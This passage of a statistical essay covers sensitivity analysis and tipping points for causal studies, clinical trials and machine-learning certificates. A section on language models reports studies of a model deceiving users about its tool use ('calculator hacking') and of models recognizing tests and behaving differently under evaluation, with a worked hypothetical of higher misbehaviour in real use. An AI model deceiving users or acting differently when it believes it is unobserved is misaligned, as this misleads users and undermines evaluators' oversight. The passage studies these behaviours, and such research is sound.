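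When $\rho$ is unknown, they suggest estimating an upper limit from a few labelled deployment cases or, if there are none, producing sets for a range of values. A user can then see how much the sets grow as $\rho$ increases. The same method gives intervals for individual treatment effects under the f-sensitivity models, which allow severe confounding as long as it is rare.

### Are the intervals narrow enough to use?

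*Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) developed an equivalent of the marginal procedure at the same time as Jin and colleagues. Its error term for an estimated propensity score is stricter than theirs, because it increases with any error in the inverse of the score, even in the safe direction, and is proportional to gamma.

They also tested how much wider the intervals were than necessary. In simulations with a target coverage of 80%, they shrank every interval around its centre until coverage fell below the target. They could remove only about 10% of the width when the noise was the same for everyone, and about 15% when it varied. The test used confounding chosen to be difficult, so more width could be removed under milder confounding.

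Yin and colleagues then tightened the intervals by requiring the weighted treated group to match the whole population on chosen functions of the covariates, which rules out some impossible weights. In their simulations, matching on the estimated propensity score alone made the intervals shorter at every gamma above 1, and the shorter intervals still met the target.

They applied their original method to 1,107 participants in a US health survey to examine whether eating a lot of fish raises blood mercury. They compared people who ate more than 12 servings in a month with people who ate at most one. Assuming no confounding, most people's 80% intervals were entirely above zero. At a gamma of 2, some intervals were still above zero, while others included it. The method can therefore give an informative interval for one person even if it is inconclusive for many others.

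Later work is less encouraging about practical use. Memmesheimer and colleagues searched the literature up to early 2025 and selected eleven papers on conformal prediction for treatment effects. They report a recurring complaint that the intervals are too wide for real applications. Many of the intervals are also no narrower for people whose outcomes are easy to predict.

*Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) narrows these intervals by adding an assumption about how a person's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so the data cannot test this assumption directly. A gamma-value based on the narrower intervals would look better, but it would depend on an assumption that gamma does not measure.

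Two other recent methods need no gamma because they handle only recorded confounders, so they offer no protection if an important variable was never recorded. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, give finite-sample guarantees for predicting the result of an intervention when the confounder is recorded. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) covers confounders that appear in past records but are unavailable when someone uses the model.

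Data from a randomized trial can replace the bound. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that uses trial data to estimate the likelihood ratio between observational and experimental outcomes. For a deployed model, the equivalent would be a sample of labelled deployment cases. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that many fields have no trial data, for example because an experiment would be unethical.

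## Judging whether a tipping point is large

Judging whether a gamma of 2 is large requires comparing it with violations of known size. Suppose the classifier's customers differ from the test set only in their share of night scenes, which is 10% in the test data and between 8% and 13% for every customer. The largest likelihood ratio is 1.3, so a tipping point of 2 is well above it. If some customers have 30% night scenes, as in the earlier example, the ratio reaches 3 and the same tipping point is too low.

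An analyst can find benchmarks for a tipping point in the existing data by treating a recorded variable as unrecorded. The other source is the results of past experiments or earlier deployed models.

### Hiding a measured covariate

To benchmark a causal study, the analyst removes one covariate, such as income, and measures the resulting confounding on the same scale as the tipping point. For Rosenbaum's gamma, this confounding is the largest factor by which income changes the odds of treatment between people who match on everything else. If that factor is 1.5, a hidden variable would have to be stronger than income to overturn the matched study whose tipping point was 2.018.

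The comparison depends on which covariates the analyst hides and how the results for different covariates are combined. As McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) explain in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, hiding one covariate at a time can mislead when several carry similar information. If the records for the classifier's photographs include time of day and brightness, hiding only the time changes little, because brightness identifies night scenes nearly as well. The analyst has to hide both to see how much night scenes matter. When combining results, comparing with the average covariate instead of the strongest makes every tipping point look larger.

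Most analysts make this comparison after the sensitivity analysis and treat the benchmark as exact, although they estimated it from the same limited data. McClean and colleagues build the comparison into the assumption instead:

$$U \le k\,M,$$

where $U$ is the unmeasured confounding, $M$ is the measured confounding, and $k$ is the new sensitivity parameter. (They write it as Γ, but $k$ avoids confusion with Rosenbaum's gamma.) A tipping point of $k=3$ means that unmeasured confounding would have to be three times as strong as the measured confounding chosen for comparison.

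They work out three versions. The simplest measures confounding by how much it changes the estimated effect. The second uses the odds of treatment on a logarithmic scale, so $k=2$ squares the odds ratio instead of doubling it. With income at 1.5, the matched study's tipping point of 2.018 becomes $\log 2.018/\log 1.5$, or about 1.7. The third averages differences in predicted outcomes over the population, which gives less weight to a small, badly confounded group. (Its printed definition applies the multiple to squared differences, while the printed bounds apply it to unsquared ones, so a 4 in the first corresponds to a 2 in the second.)

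McClean and colleagues applied the first version to 5,000 births in Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1991. They estimated that a mother's smoking lowers her baby's weight by 272 grams, with a 95% confidence interval from 184 to 360. The parents' education was the strongest measured confounder, and leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 grams. A hidden confounder would need 5.8 times (272/47) the influence of education to bring the estimate to zero, and 3.9 times (184/47) to bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero.

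But the 47 grams had its own confidence interval, from 0 to 118. After allowing for this uncertainty, the interval for the effect of smoking reached zero at a $k$ of about 3, so the usual comparison overstated the tolerance. The correction can also move the interval further from zero, because both estimates come from the same births and their errors can partly cancel. For $k$ below 2, the calibrated interval stayed further from zero than the standard one.

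An analyst can apply the same idea to a certificate. For the customer with 20% night scenes, correcting for the time of day raised the classifier's error rate by 2.8 percentage points, leaving it 2.2 points below the limit. Dividing 2.2 by 2.8 gives a $k$ of 0.8, so an unrecorded difference four-fifths as influential as the time of day could break the guarantee. This comparison is easier to judge than the remaining likelihood ratio of 1.29. McClean and colleagues mention covariate shift only as a direction for future work.

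### The robustness value

Many recent benchmarks use a different tolerance number, the robustness value, which Cinelli and Hazlett introduced in 2020. The recorded covariates leave some of the variation in the treatment and the outcome unexplained. The robustness value is the share of this remaining variation that a confounder would have to explain, the same share for each, before it could bring the estimate to zero.

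Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, give a version that works with flexible machine-learning models. If the confounder explains a share $R_Y^2$ of the remaining variation in the outcome and a share $R_D^2$ on the treatment side, then

$$\text{bias} \;\le\; S\sqrt{R_Y^2\cdot\frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}},$$

where $S$ is a scale that the analyst computes from the data. Setting both shares to $r$ and the bias equal to the estimate gives

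$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r}}=\frac{|\text{estimate}|}{S},$$

and the solution $r$ is the robustness value. To allow for sampling error, the analyst finds the share that would bring the confidence limit to zero.

Bach and colleagues took their example from the travel company Booking.com, but reported results for simulated data to protect confidentiality. They examined whether buying an extra, such as a taxi transfer, leads customers to make more accommodation bookings over the next six months. The estimated effect was 0.123 bookings, and the robustness value was 5.4%, or 4.8% after accounting for sampling error. The obvious possible confounder is customer loyalty, which the data capture only partly. Bach and colleagues therefore left out the variables describing a customer's membership, which they considered similar to loyalty.

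These variables explained 11% of the remaining variation in the outcome but only 0.3% in the treatment. Although 11% is twice the robustness value, a confounder as strong as these variables could lower the estimate only to 0.084. Like the E-value, the robustness value is one point on a curve, and a confounder can exceed it for either the outcome or the treatment without overturning the result.

Since the data were simulated, the true effect was known to be 0.070. Hidden confounding had created a bias of 0.053, about 1.4 times the 0.039 that the benchmark allowed for. The effect was positive, as the analysis concluded, but even after benchmarking, the lower confidence limit (0.071) was slightly above the true effect. In the company's actual analysis, hiding all the variables related to loyalty made the lower bound negative. Data scientists and other experts at the company judged confounding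 that strong implausible, so the favourable verdict depended on their judgment as well as on the benchmark.

The same method applies when some outcomes are missing. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) studies the gender wage gap in a US survey in which some employed people did not report their wages. Among college graduates, women earned an estimated 12% or so less than comparable men, and the estimate had a robustness value of 6.3%. A hidden variable of that strength would explain 6.3% of the remaining variation in both wages and the tendency to report them, more than any measured covariate did.

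Hiding marital status changed the estimated gap by 0.55 percentage points, the most of any group of covariates. Education explained more of both wages and reporting, but hiding it barely changed the estimated gap because the two effects were only weakly related. An analyst should therefore consider both the shares explained and the change in the estimate.

### From a trial to a wider population

The problem closest to that of a certificate is generalizing a randomized trial. A trial gives a valid result for its own participants, but a drug may work differently in the wider population. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, express the resulting bias as a product:

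$$\text{bias}=\text{effect of the hidden variable on the benefit}\times\text{difference in its average}.$$

If a drug's benefit is 5 points larger in patients who take it reliably, and 80% of trial participants but only 50% of other patients do so, the trial overstates the average benefit by $5\times0.3=1.5$ points. The same calculation applies to the classifier. Its error rate is 27.8 points higher at night, and one customer's share of night scenes is 20 percentage points higher than the test set's, so the error rate rises by $27.8\times0.2\approx5.6$ points, from 5% to 10.6%.

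Asiaee and colleagues define their robustness value as the share of the differences in benefit that the hidden variable explains, multiplied by the share of selection into the trial that it explains. If the two shares are equal, a value of 0.04 means that each is 20%, so it is not comparable with Booking.com's 5.4%. In a simulated example, the value was 0.292, or 54% for each share.

They illustrate benchmarking with a hypothetical trial that has a robustness value of 0.04, in which age, the strongest measured covariate, has a product of 0.02. They conclude that a hidden variable would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the result. But in their formula the bias grows with the square root of the product, so the hidden variable would need to cause only 1.4 times as much bias as age. Reporting the bias ratio, as in the simplest calibrated model, avoids this confusion.

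### When an experiment reveals the bias

A benchmark from measured covariates may be wrong, and an experiment can show by how much. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices, while the owners of other devices could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, estimated the feature's effects from the voluntary users and compared these estimates with the experiment's results.

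| | General performance | Outcome the feature targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from voluntary users | matched the experiment | 54% decline |
| Experiment | small increase | 43% decline |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |

The estimate of the feature's effect on general performance was accurate, but its robustness value was tiny because the effect was only 0.021 on a scale with a standard deviation of 6.7, and a weak confounder could have produced all of it. The estimate for the targeted outcome was biased, yet it had a huge robustness value because the effect was so large that even a substantial bias left the estimate far from zero.

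The 74.8% therefore supports the true claim that the feature reduces the targeted outcome, but not the figure of 54%. If the feature were worth its cost only when it reduced the outcome by more than 50%, the relevant robustness value would be about 10%, by the formula above. For this reason, Young and Dillon recommend testing against limits other than zero, such as the cost of treatment.

Benchmarking did not reveal the bias either. The measured covariates hardly predicted the targeted outcome, so the researchers used the strongest covariate from the analysis of general performance as the benchmark. A hidden confounder of that strength would have moved the estimate by about one percentage point, but the actual gap was 11 points. If a single confounder caused the whole gap, the same formula implies that it explained about 26% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome,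 while the best measured covariate explained 0.26% of the variation in the outcome.

Among devices with the feature, the model of the targeted outcome had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. This was a warning sign, because recorded variables that predict an outcome this poorly are a weak basis for judging how much the unrecorded ones could matter. Young and Dillon note that in other data, from a job-training programme, the estimates that looked most fragile were also the most biased, but their own results show that this pattern is unreliable.

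### What an observed change proves

Once a model is in use and someone has labelled some of its cases, the change in its error rate gives information about gamma. Suppose the error rate rises from $p$ in testing to $q$ in deployment. The cases that the model gets wrong have become $q/p$ times as common, so their average likelihood ratio is $q/p$, and at least one of them must have a ratio that large. The cases it gets right have become rarer by a factor of $(1-p)/(1-q)$. Therefore

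$$\gamma \;\ge\; \max\left(\frac{q}{p},\;\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right).$$

If the error rate falls, $p$ and $q$ swap. For the customer with 30% night scenes, the rise from 5% to 10.6% means gamma is at least 2.1, and its true value is 3.

There is no limit to how far the true gamma can exceed this minimum. For a customer with no night scenes, the error rate falls to 2.2%, which implies a gamma of at least 2.25. But night scenes have a likelihood ratio of zero for this customer, so no finite gamma covers the shift. We also can't infer the size of a shift from an unchanged error rate, because new errors may have replaced old ones.

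Sampling error lowers the minimum further. If the 10.6% comes from 53 errors in 500 labelled photographs, the lower 95% limit for the deployment error rate is about 8.3%. Dividing this limit by the upper limit of 5.36% for the test error rate gives a gamma of at least 1.55, with 90% confidence.

For a simple error-rate guarantee, though, $q/p$ is the right number to compare with the tipping point. The tipping point is usually the limit divided by $p$, and the guarantee fails exactly when $q$ exceeds the limit. A developer who has measured the error rate for ten earlier customers can list ten values of $q/p$. If three are above 2, a tipping point of 2 is too low to be reassuring, whatever the underlying gammas were. This assumes that the next customer will resemble the earlier ones.

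Hospital data provide some real ratios for comparison. The two hospitals in Subbaswamy and colleagues' sepsis study tested 11% and 23% of their patients, so gamma between them was at least 2.1. When the AUC of the commercial sepsis model fell from 0.73 to 0.63, the share of pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 27% to 37%, a factor of 1.37. A pair's likelihood ratio is the product of the two patients' ratios within their own groups. At least one of these must therefore have reached $\sqrt{1.37}$, or about 1.17, so a loss of accuracy that matters to doctors can establish only a very small lower bound on gamma.

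### Language models before and after release

Developers of language models can make similar comparisons at each release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often the new answers fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, they counted the same misbehaviour in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

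Across three releases, most predicted rates were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have computed a tipping point of almost 6, which seems large compared with the usual error, and would still have exceeded the limit.

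Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. Williams and colleagues separated those differences from changes in users' requests by having GPT-5.4 answer both old and new conversations in the same simulated environment. Without the differences from the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is the figure to compare with a tipping point for a shift in users' requests, at least between these two releases. A developer who cannot reproduce the live system needs a much larger margin.

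Predicting from older data, public conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Rates also often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. A single measurement soon after release is therefore a poor guide to how far the rate can drift.

Overall, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better mainly in categories whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production results, but the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the release.

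Some apparent shifts come from the way a test measures behaviour. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that organizes a model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of the model. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It split up the questions and usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the parts on.

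In a separate experiment, changing questions from multiple-choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement and not to a change in the models' underlying safety, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another language model graded the open-ended ones. One model's score on a bias test could rise from 90% to 99%, cutting its failure rate from 10% to 1%. If that change were treated as a distribution shift, it would prove a gamma of at least 10, so an analyst has to check that both error rates count the same thing before computing a ratio.

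Averages can also hide score changes in opposite directions. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A ratio observed for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even under the same change.

### Tests that a model recognizes

A language model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the conversations from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the conversations from real use. The conversations it did not classify as tests make up 94.6% of real use and at most 1.1% of the test data, so gamma is at least 94.6/1.1 = 86.

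Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 2% of the others. With the shares above, its misbehaviour rate would be about 0.12% in testing and 1.9% in use, which is about 16 times as high. If the limit were 0.5%, the tipping point would be about 4, and the guarantee would fail because the rate in use would be nearly four times the limit.

This example assumes that the model acts on what it recognizes. The classification experiment shows only that GPT-5.2 can tell the difference when asked. However, in 1.2–26.8% of alignment test conversations, the model reasoned explicitly that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use. An automated judge more often concluded that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions in these tests than in simulated deployments.

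If the certificate conditions only on recorded features, such as a request's topic and language, then signs that the request is a test go unrecorded. The model can therefore behave differently in testing and in use on requests with the same recorded features, which is a shift in outcomes given the covariates. The analyst cannot estimate the size of this shift by hiding a measured covariate, because benchmarking a feature requires cases with different values of it, and nearly every case in the test data looks like a test.

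Simulated deployment reduces the problem because it starts from real conversations. In the simulations, three measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. The method can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Can measured covariates stand in for unmeasured ones?

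The test-recognition problem is an extreme case of a general objection to benchmarking, which is that the strength of measured covariates implies nothing about the strength of unmeasured ones. Researchers may have recorded the most important variables, or only those that were easy to collect. Young and Dillon suspect that convenience explains their biased result, since the Windows team had recorded a standard set of characteristics that it used in many analyses. McClean and colleagues add that an analyst can abuse the method by choosing weak covariates to make the tipping point seem large.

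The objection is logically correct, but a benchmark is still useful as a unit of measurement, even though it doesn't by itself show that hidden confounding is small. Few doctors can judge whether a hidden variable might double the odds of treatment, but they may well have a view on whether something missing from the birth records could matter three times as much as the parents' education. A critic can then propose a specific confounder and others can look for evidence about it, as with Cornfield's hypothetical hormone, which would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

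This reply works best when analysts suspect a particular variable and the data include a similar one. Booking.com's analysts suspected loyalty and had membership records, and even there the simulated confounder did 1.4 times as much damage as the benchmark. A tipping point only slightly above the benchmark therefore offers little reassurance. If nobody can name a likely variable, the case for a large tolerance depends on showing that the recorded variables include the strongest known causes of the outcome. If the suspected feature never varies in the test data, no recorded variable can substitute for it, and the analyst needs labelled cases from deployment or a close simulation of it.

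## Reporting a tipping point, and who then makes the judgment

Drug companies and regulators already report tipping points, mainly for clinical trials in which some patients dropped out. Reports on machine-learning models could do the same. In those trials, people have disagreed about what a tipping point means even when they computed it from the same data.

### Tipping points in clinical trials

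Randomization protects a trial from confounding, but not from the bias that can arise when patients leave before their outcomes are measured. The usual analysis assumes that patients who left would have done as well as patients with the same recorded covariates who stayed, which cannot be tested with the trial's data.

The international guideline, ICH E9(R1), defines sensitivity analysis as a series of analyses that explore how robust the main result is to departures from its modelling assumptions and to limitations in the data, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues, 2025). *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators increasingly ask for tipping-point analyses when the patients who left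 a study may differ in prognosis from those who stayed. The paper, by statisticians at Novartis and Eli Lilly, describes how to run one when the outcome is the time until an event such as death.

1. Choose the patients whose outcomes need filling in. They are usually the early dropouts from the arm whose losses may have flattered the new drug.
2. Fit a model of the hazard in that arm, which is the rate of events among patients who have not yet had one. At this stage the model treats the dropouts like everyone else.
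3. Multiply the dropouts' hazard after they left by a factor $\delta$. It is above 1 for the drug arm, which makes the missing outcomes worse, and below 1 for the control arm, which makes them better.
4. Simulate the missing event times many times, estimate the drug's effect in each completed dataset, and combine the estimates in a way that allows for the uncertainty about the missing times.
5. Move $\delta$ away from 1 until the conclusion fails, usually when the confidence interval for the hazard ratio first includes 1.

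Two cruder methods need no model of the hazard. One assigns a chosen number of dropouts the most extreme outcome possible, either an immediate event in the drug arm or no event until the end of the trial in the control arm. The other assigns dropouts event times taken from the patients who did best or worst. Oodally and colleagues call both methods ad hoc because they lack theoretical justification, though regulators often request them when more patients leave one arm than the other.

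### Two trials and three scales

The CodeBreaK 200 trial compared sotorasib, a new lung-cancer drug, with the older drug docetaxel. Sotorasib lowered the hazard of progression or death by about a third (hazard ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.86). But patients knew which drug they would get, and 13% of those assigned to docetaxel never took it, compared with 1.2% in the sotorasib arm. If the patients who left were healthier, the docetaxel arm looks worse than it should.

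The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the result would tip if the docetaxel dropouts had a 55% lower hazard than the docetaxel patients who stayed. The drug's sponsor presented a different, ad hoc analysis to show that the result was robust, and called the FDA's assumptions too optimistic about the control arm.

Oodally and colleagues reconstructed the data from published survival curves and applied all three methods. They did the same for ExteNET, a trial of the drug neratinib in early breast cancer, in which more patients left the drug arm.

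| What has to be true of the dropouts for the result to tip | CodeBreaK 200 (docetaxel arm) | ExteNET (neratinib arm) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in their hazard | 55% lower | 120% higher |
| Number with the most extreme outcome | 5 of 21 | 15 of 97 |
| Event times borrowed from | the best 45% | the worst 55% |

They warn against comparing these numbers across methods, because each method changes the data differently. They recommend translating the tipping point into a clinical scenario and judging whether that scenario is plausible. A useful reference point for the drug arm is the value of $\delta$ at which its dropouts would do only as well as the control arm. They also advise setting the range of $\delta$ in advance, comparing the dropouts' recorded characteristics with those of other patients, and plotting the survival curves before and after filling in the missing outcomes.

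Even with this advice, Oodally and colleagues reach no clear verdict on CodeBreaK 200. At the tipping point, the docetaxel dropouts would have had $0.45/0.66=0.68$ times the hazard of patients on sotorasib. They call this unlikely, because dropouts could hardly have found a better treatment than sotorasib. But they also think the filled-in survival curve does not look overly optimistic, and the result may lack robustness, as the FDA found. Their argument about treatments is weak, since the dropouts might have done better simply because they were healthier to begin with.

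For ExteNET, the paper judges the tipping point highly improbable because it would give the neratinib dropouts about three times the control arm's hazard. That figure seems to come from dividing by 0.72 where the paper should have multiplied. The neratinib arm had 0.72 times the control arm's hazard, so a 120% increase gives $2.2\times0.72=1.58$ times the control arm's hazard, not $2.2/0.72=3.06$. A hazard 58% higher than the control arm's is much more plausible for patients who left early than a tripled one. Readers can correct the mistake because the paper reports the numbers behind its judgment.

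Other recent guidance also leaves experts to judge plausibility. Fang and colleagues, who include three FDA statisticians, note that methods such as the E-value need no model of the confounder but still require expert judgment, for example to select a threshold. They add that if a method models the confounder, the analyst must also justify that model and should, in theory, run a second sensitivity analysis on the first.

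### A report for the classifier

A report on a model can use the same ingredients. For the running example, which made 500 errors on 10,000 test photographs, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The share of photographs that the classifier labels wrongly in use stays at or below the limit. |
| Test data | 1,000 night scenes with 300 errors and 9,000 daytime scenes with 200 errors. |
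| Limit | 10%. The curve below covers other limits. |
| Scale | $\gamma$, the largest factor by which any kind of case, counting inputs and labels together, may become more or less common. |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided, for the whole curve at once. |
| Tipping point | 1.87 |
| Benchmarks | A customer with 20% night scenes has an error rate of 7.8%, or 1.6 times the test error. A customer with 30% has 10.6%, or 2.1 times the test error, which exceeds the limit. |
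| Shifts not covered | Kinds of photograph missing from the test data, redefined labels, people who search for images that fool the classifier, and later changes to the classifier or the camera software. |

The curve shows how much shift each limit allows:

| Highest acceptable error rate | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.12 |
| 8% | 1.49 |
| 10% | 1.87 |
| 15% | 2.80 |
| 20% | 3.73 |

Because the choice of scale can reverse a ranking, the report should also give the gap between the limit and the upper confidence limit, which is 4.6 percentage points. This gap corresponds to the G-value that Fang and colleagues describe, the distance from the value that would overturn a finding to the nearest confidence limit. If customers send a new kind of photograph that the classifier always gets wrong, and nothing else changes, those photographs can make up 4.9% of the total before the error rate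 passes 10%.

The list of shifts not covered may be the most important entry for some buyers. If the list includes thermal images, for example, a company whose cameras take them can see that none of the other numbers apply.

### An assumed limit in place of an assumed radius

Researchers who report a fixed-radius certificate choose the size of shift for the reader, and those who report a tipping point choose the acceptable error rate.

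A medical example in *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026), which describes software for sensitivity analysis, shows how much the choice of limit matters. Among 5,735 critically ill patients, those who had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart had 6.3 more deaths per 100 within 30 days than similar patients who did not. Hait supposes that 40% of the catheterized patients and 20% of the others had some hidden trait, and calculates how strongly that trait must be associated with death to overturn various conclusions.

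| Conclusion | Odds ratio that overturns it |
|---|---|
| At least 2 extra deaths per 100, with 95% confidence | 1.62 |
| Some extra deaths, with 95% confidence | 2.86 |
| At least 2 extra deaths per 100, ignoring sampling error | 3.39 |
| Some extra deaths, ignoring sampling error | 6.37 |

All four are correct tipping points for the same data. Hait stresses the difference between 3.39 and 6.37 and points out that a single robustness number is the answer to only one of these questions. The measured covariates had odds ratios with death of about 0.7 to 1.4, far from 6.37 but much closer to 1.62. The tipping points also depend on the assumed frequencies. If 30% of catheterized patients had the trait instead of 40%, the last two figures would rise to 14 and about 700.

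For a plain error rate, a reader can work out the whole curve from one tipping point and its limit, because the worst error is proportional to $\gamma$ over the useful range. This fails for more complicated curves, such as the conditional bound of $4\%+1\%\times\gamma$ for a classifier that always gets 4% of photographs wrong. Its tipping point is 6 for a limit of 10% and 3 for a limit of 7%, whereas scaling the 6 in proportion to the limit would give 4.2. Readers therefore need the whole curve to choose both the limit and the size of shift for themselves.

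### Why readers might judge better

Different readers expect different shifts. A photo agency that rarely works at night and a security firm that mostly photographs car parks at night can each read the curve at the shift they expect, whereas a certificate with a fixed radius gives both the same answer.

In a 2021 model of scientific communication, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro considered an analyst who reports to people with different beliefs and aims. The best report for such an audience can differ from the best choice for a single decision-maker, since people who disagree need the data in a form that each of them can use. A worst-case curve gives them information that they can't get from a simple verdict of "robust".

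Philosophers of science have argued about the same division of labour since the 1950s. Richard Rudner claimed in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let the people who act on those probabilities weigh the consequences.

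A worst-case curve provides less than Jeffrey asked for, because it gives no probability for a shift of any size. It is closer to Gregor Betz's 2013 proposal that scientists can avoid value judgments by hedging their findings until nobody could reasonably doubt them. One such finding is "If no kind of case becomes more than 1.5 times as common, the error rate is at most 8.0%", which the author can assert without taking a view on whether the condition holds.

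*The E-Value in Regression* (2026) recommends that researchers report E-values, that editors and reviewers request them, and that readers calculate them. Readers can calculate an E-value if they have a risk ratio, and can compute the classifier's curve if they have its error counts.

### What the author still decides

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that it is the right one. Similarly, whoever wrote the classifier's report has accepted that the test labels are correct, that the photographs are independent and that 95% confidence is enough.

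The choice of confidence level hardly affects the classifier's tipping point, which is 1.89 at 90% confidence and 1.82 at 99%. For the warehouse robot that had no failures in 3,000 trials, however, the tipping point is 13 at 90% confidence and 6.5 at 99%. A buyer who sees only one of the robot's figures cannot tell that the author could have doubled or halved it by choosing a different confidence level.

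The author also picks the scale and the benchmarks, and defines what counts as an error. For a related problem, Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, measure robustness by how many of an analyst's decisions, such as which covariates to include, have to change before the data stop supporting a claim. The author first declares a list of reasonable alternatives. Adding valid alternatives can only lower this number or leave it unchanged, so an author can make the claim look more robust by leaving some out.

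They tested this on a well-known dataset about a job-training programme. It took three changes to turn a significant loss of earnings into a significant gain with a short list of alternatives, but only one with a longer list. They then cut the longer list to four analyses in various ways, and up to 58% of the resulting lists would have led to the wrong conclusion that no change could overturn the claim. Benchmarks for a model behave the same way, because the worst shift on a list can get worse but not better as the list grows.

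Some readers also lack the knowledge to use the number. A small clinic that buys a diagnostic model may never have seen how such models behave at other clinics, while the developer may have watched it at fifty. If the developer publishes a curve without saying which shifts are likely, the clinic has to guess what the developer already knows. A fixed radius is more useful to the clinic if the developer explains how it follows from past shifts. The best report for such a reader contains the curve, the developer's estimate of which shifts are likely, and the evidence for that estimate.

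Somebody eventually has to decide whether to use the model. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientists who advise policymakers often have to convert their beliefs into cruder categories, and that choosing how to convert them involves values. When a manager asks whether a classifier is robust enough, whoever answers yes or no has to decide how serious a wrong answer would be. The manager may not be the one harmed by a mistake. Patients have never seen the report on the model that reads their scans, so they have no say when the judgment is left to the report's readers.

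### What authors do with their numbers

The best evidence on how researchers use E-values in practice comes from *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020). Blum and colleagues looked for every paper up to the end of 2018 that cited one of the two founding E-value papers and reported E-values for its own data. They found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

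| Authors' view of confounding | Number of E-values | Median E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 |
| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 |
| No comment | 125 | 2.02 |

The authors' verdicts therefore had little to do with the size of the E-value. This could be reasonable, since the same E-value can be more reassuring in one field than in another. But an author who reasoned this way would have to mention the field's confounders, and more than three-quarters of the papers did not. In most papers, the authors seem to have reported the E-value alongside a conclusion they would have reached anyway.

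VanderWeele and Mathur were encouraged that, in the same data, the median E-value for the confidence limit was higher where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter (1.49) than where they thought it likely (1.28), although nobody tested whether this difference could be due to chance. They were more troubled that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate. They also pointed out that papers without E-values were no better. Blum and colleagues had matched 69 of the papers with others from the same journal issues that didn't report E-values, and 52 of these comparison papers did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

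Recent papers still describe their own tipping points with adjectives such as "moderate". *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a US survey to study whether worry about local driving makes people less enthusiastic about AI in general, and therefore less likely to think that AI drives better than humans. The E-value for this indirect effect was 1.16, or 1.12 at the confidence limit, which the paper calls a moderate threshold. By the usual formula, an E-value of 1.16 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.02. Another of the paper's sensitivity analyses found that a residual correlation of 0.02 could remove the effect, and the paper advises caution about that result.

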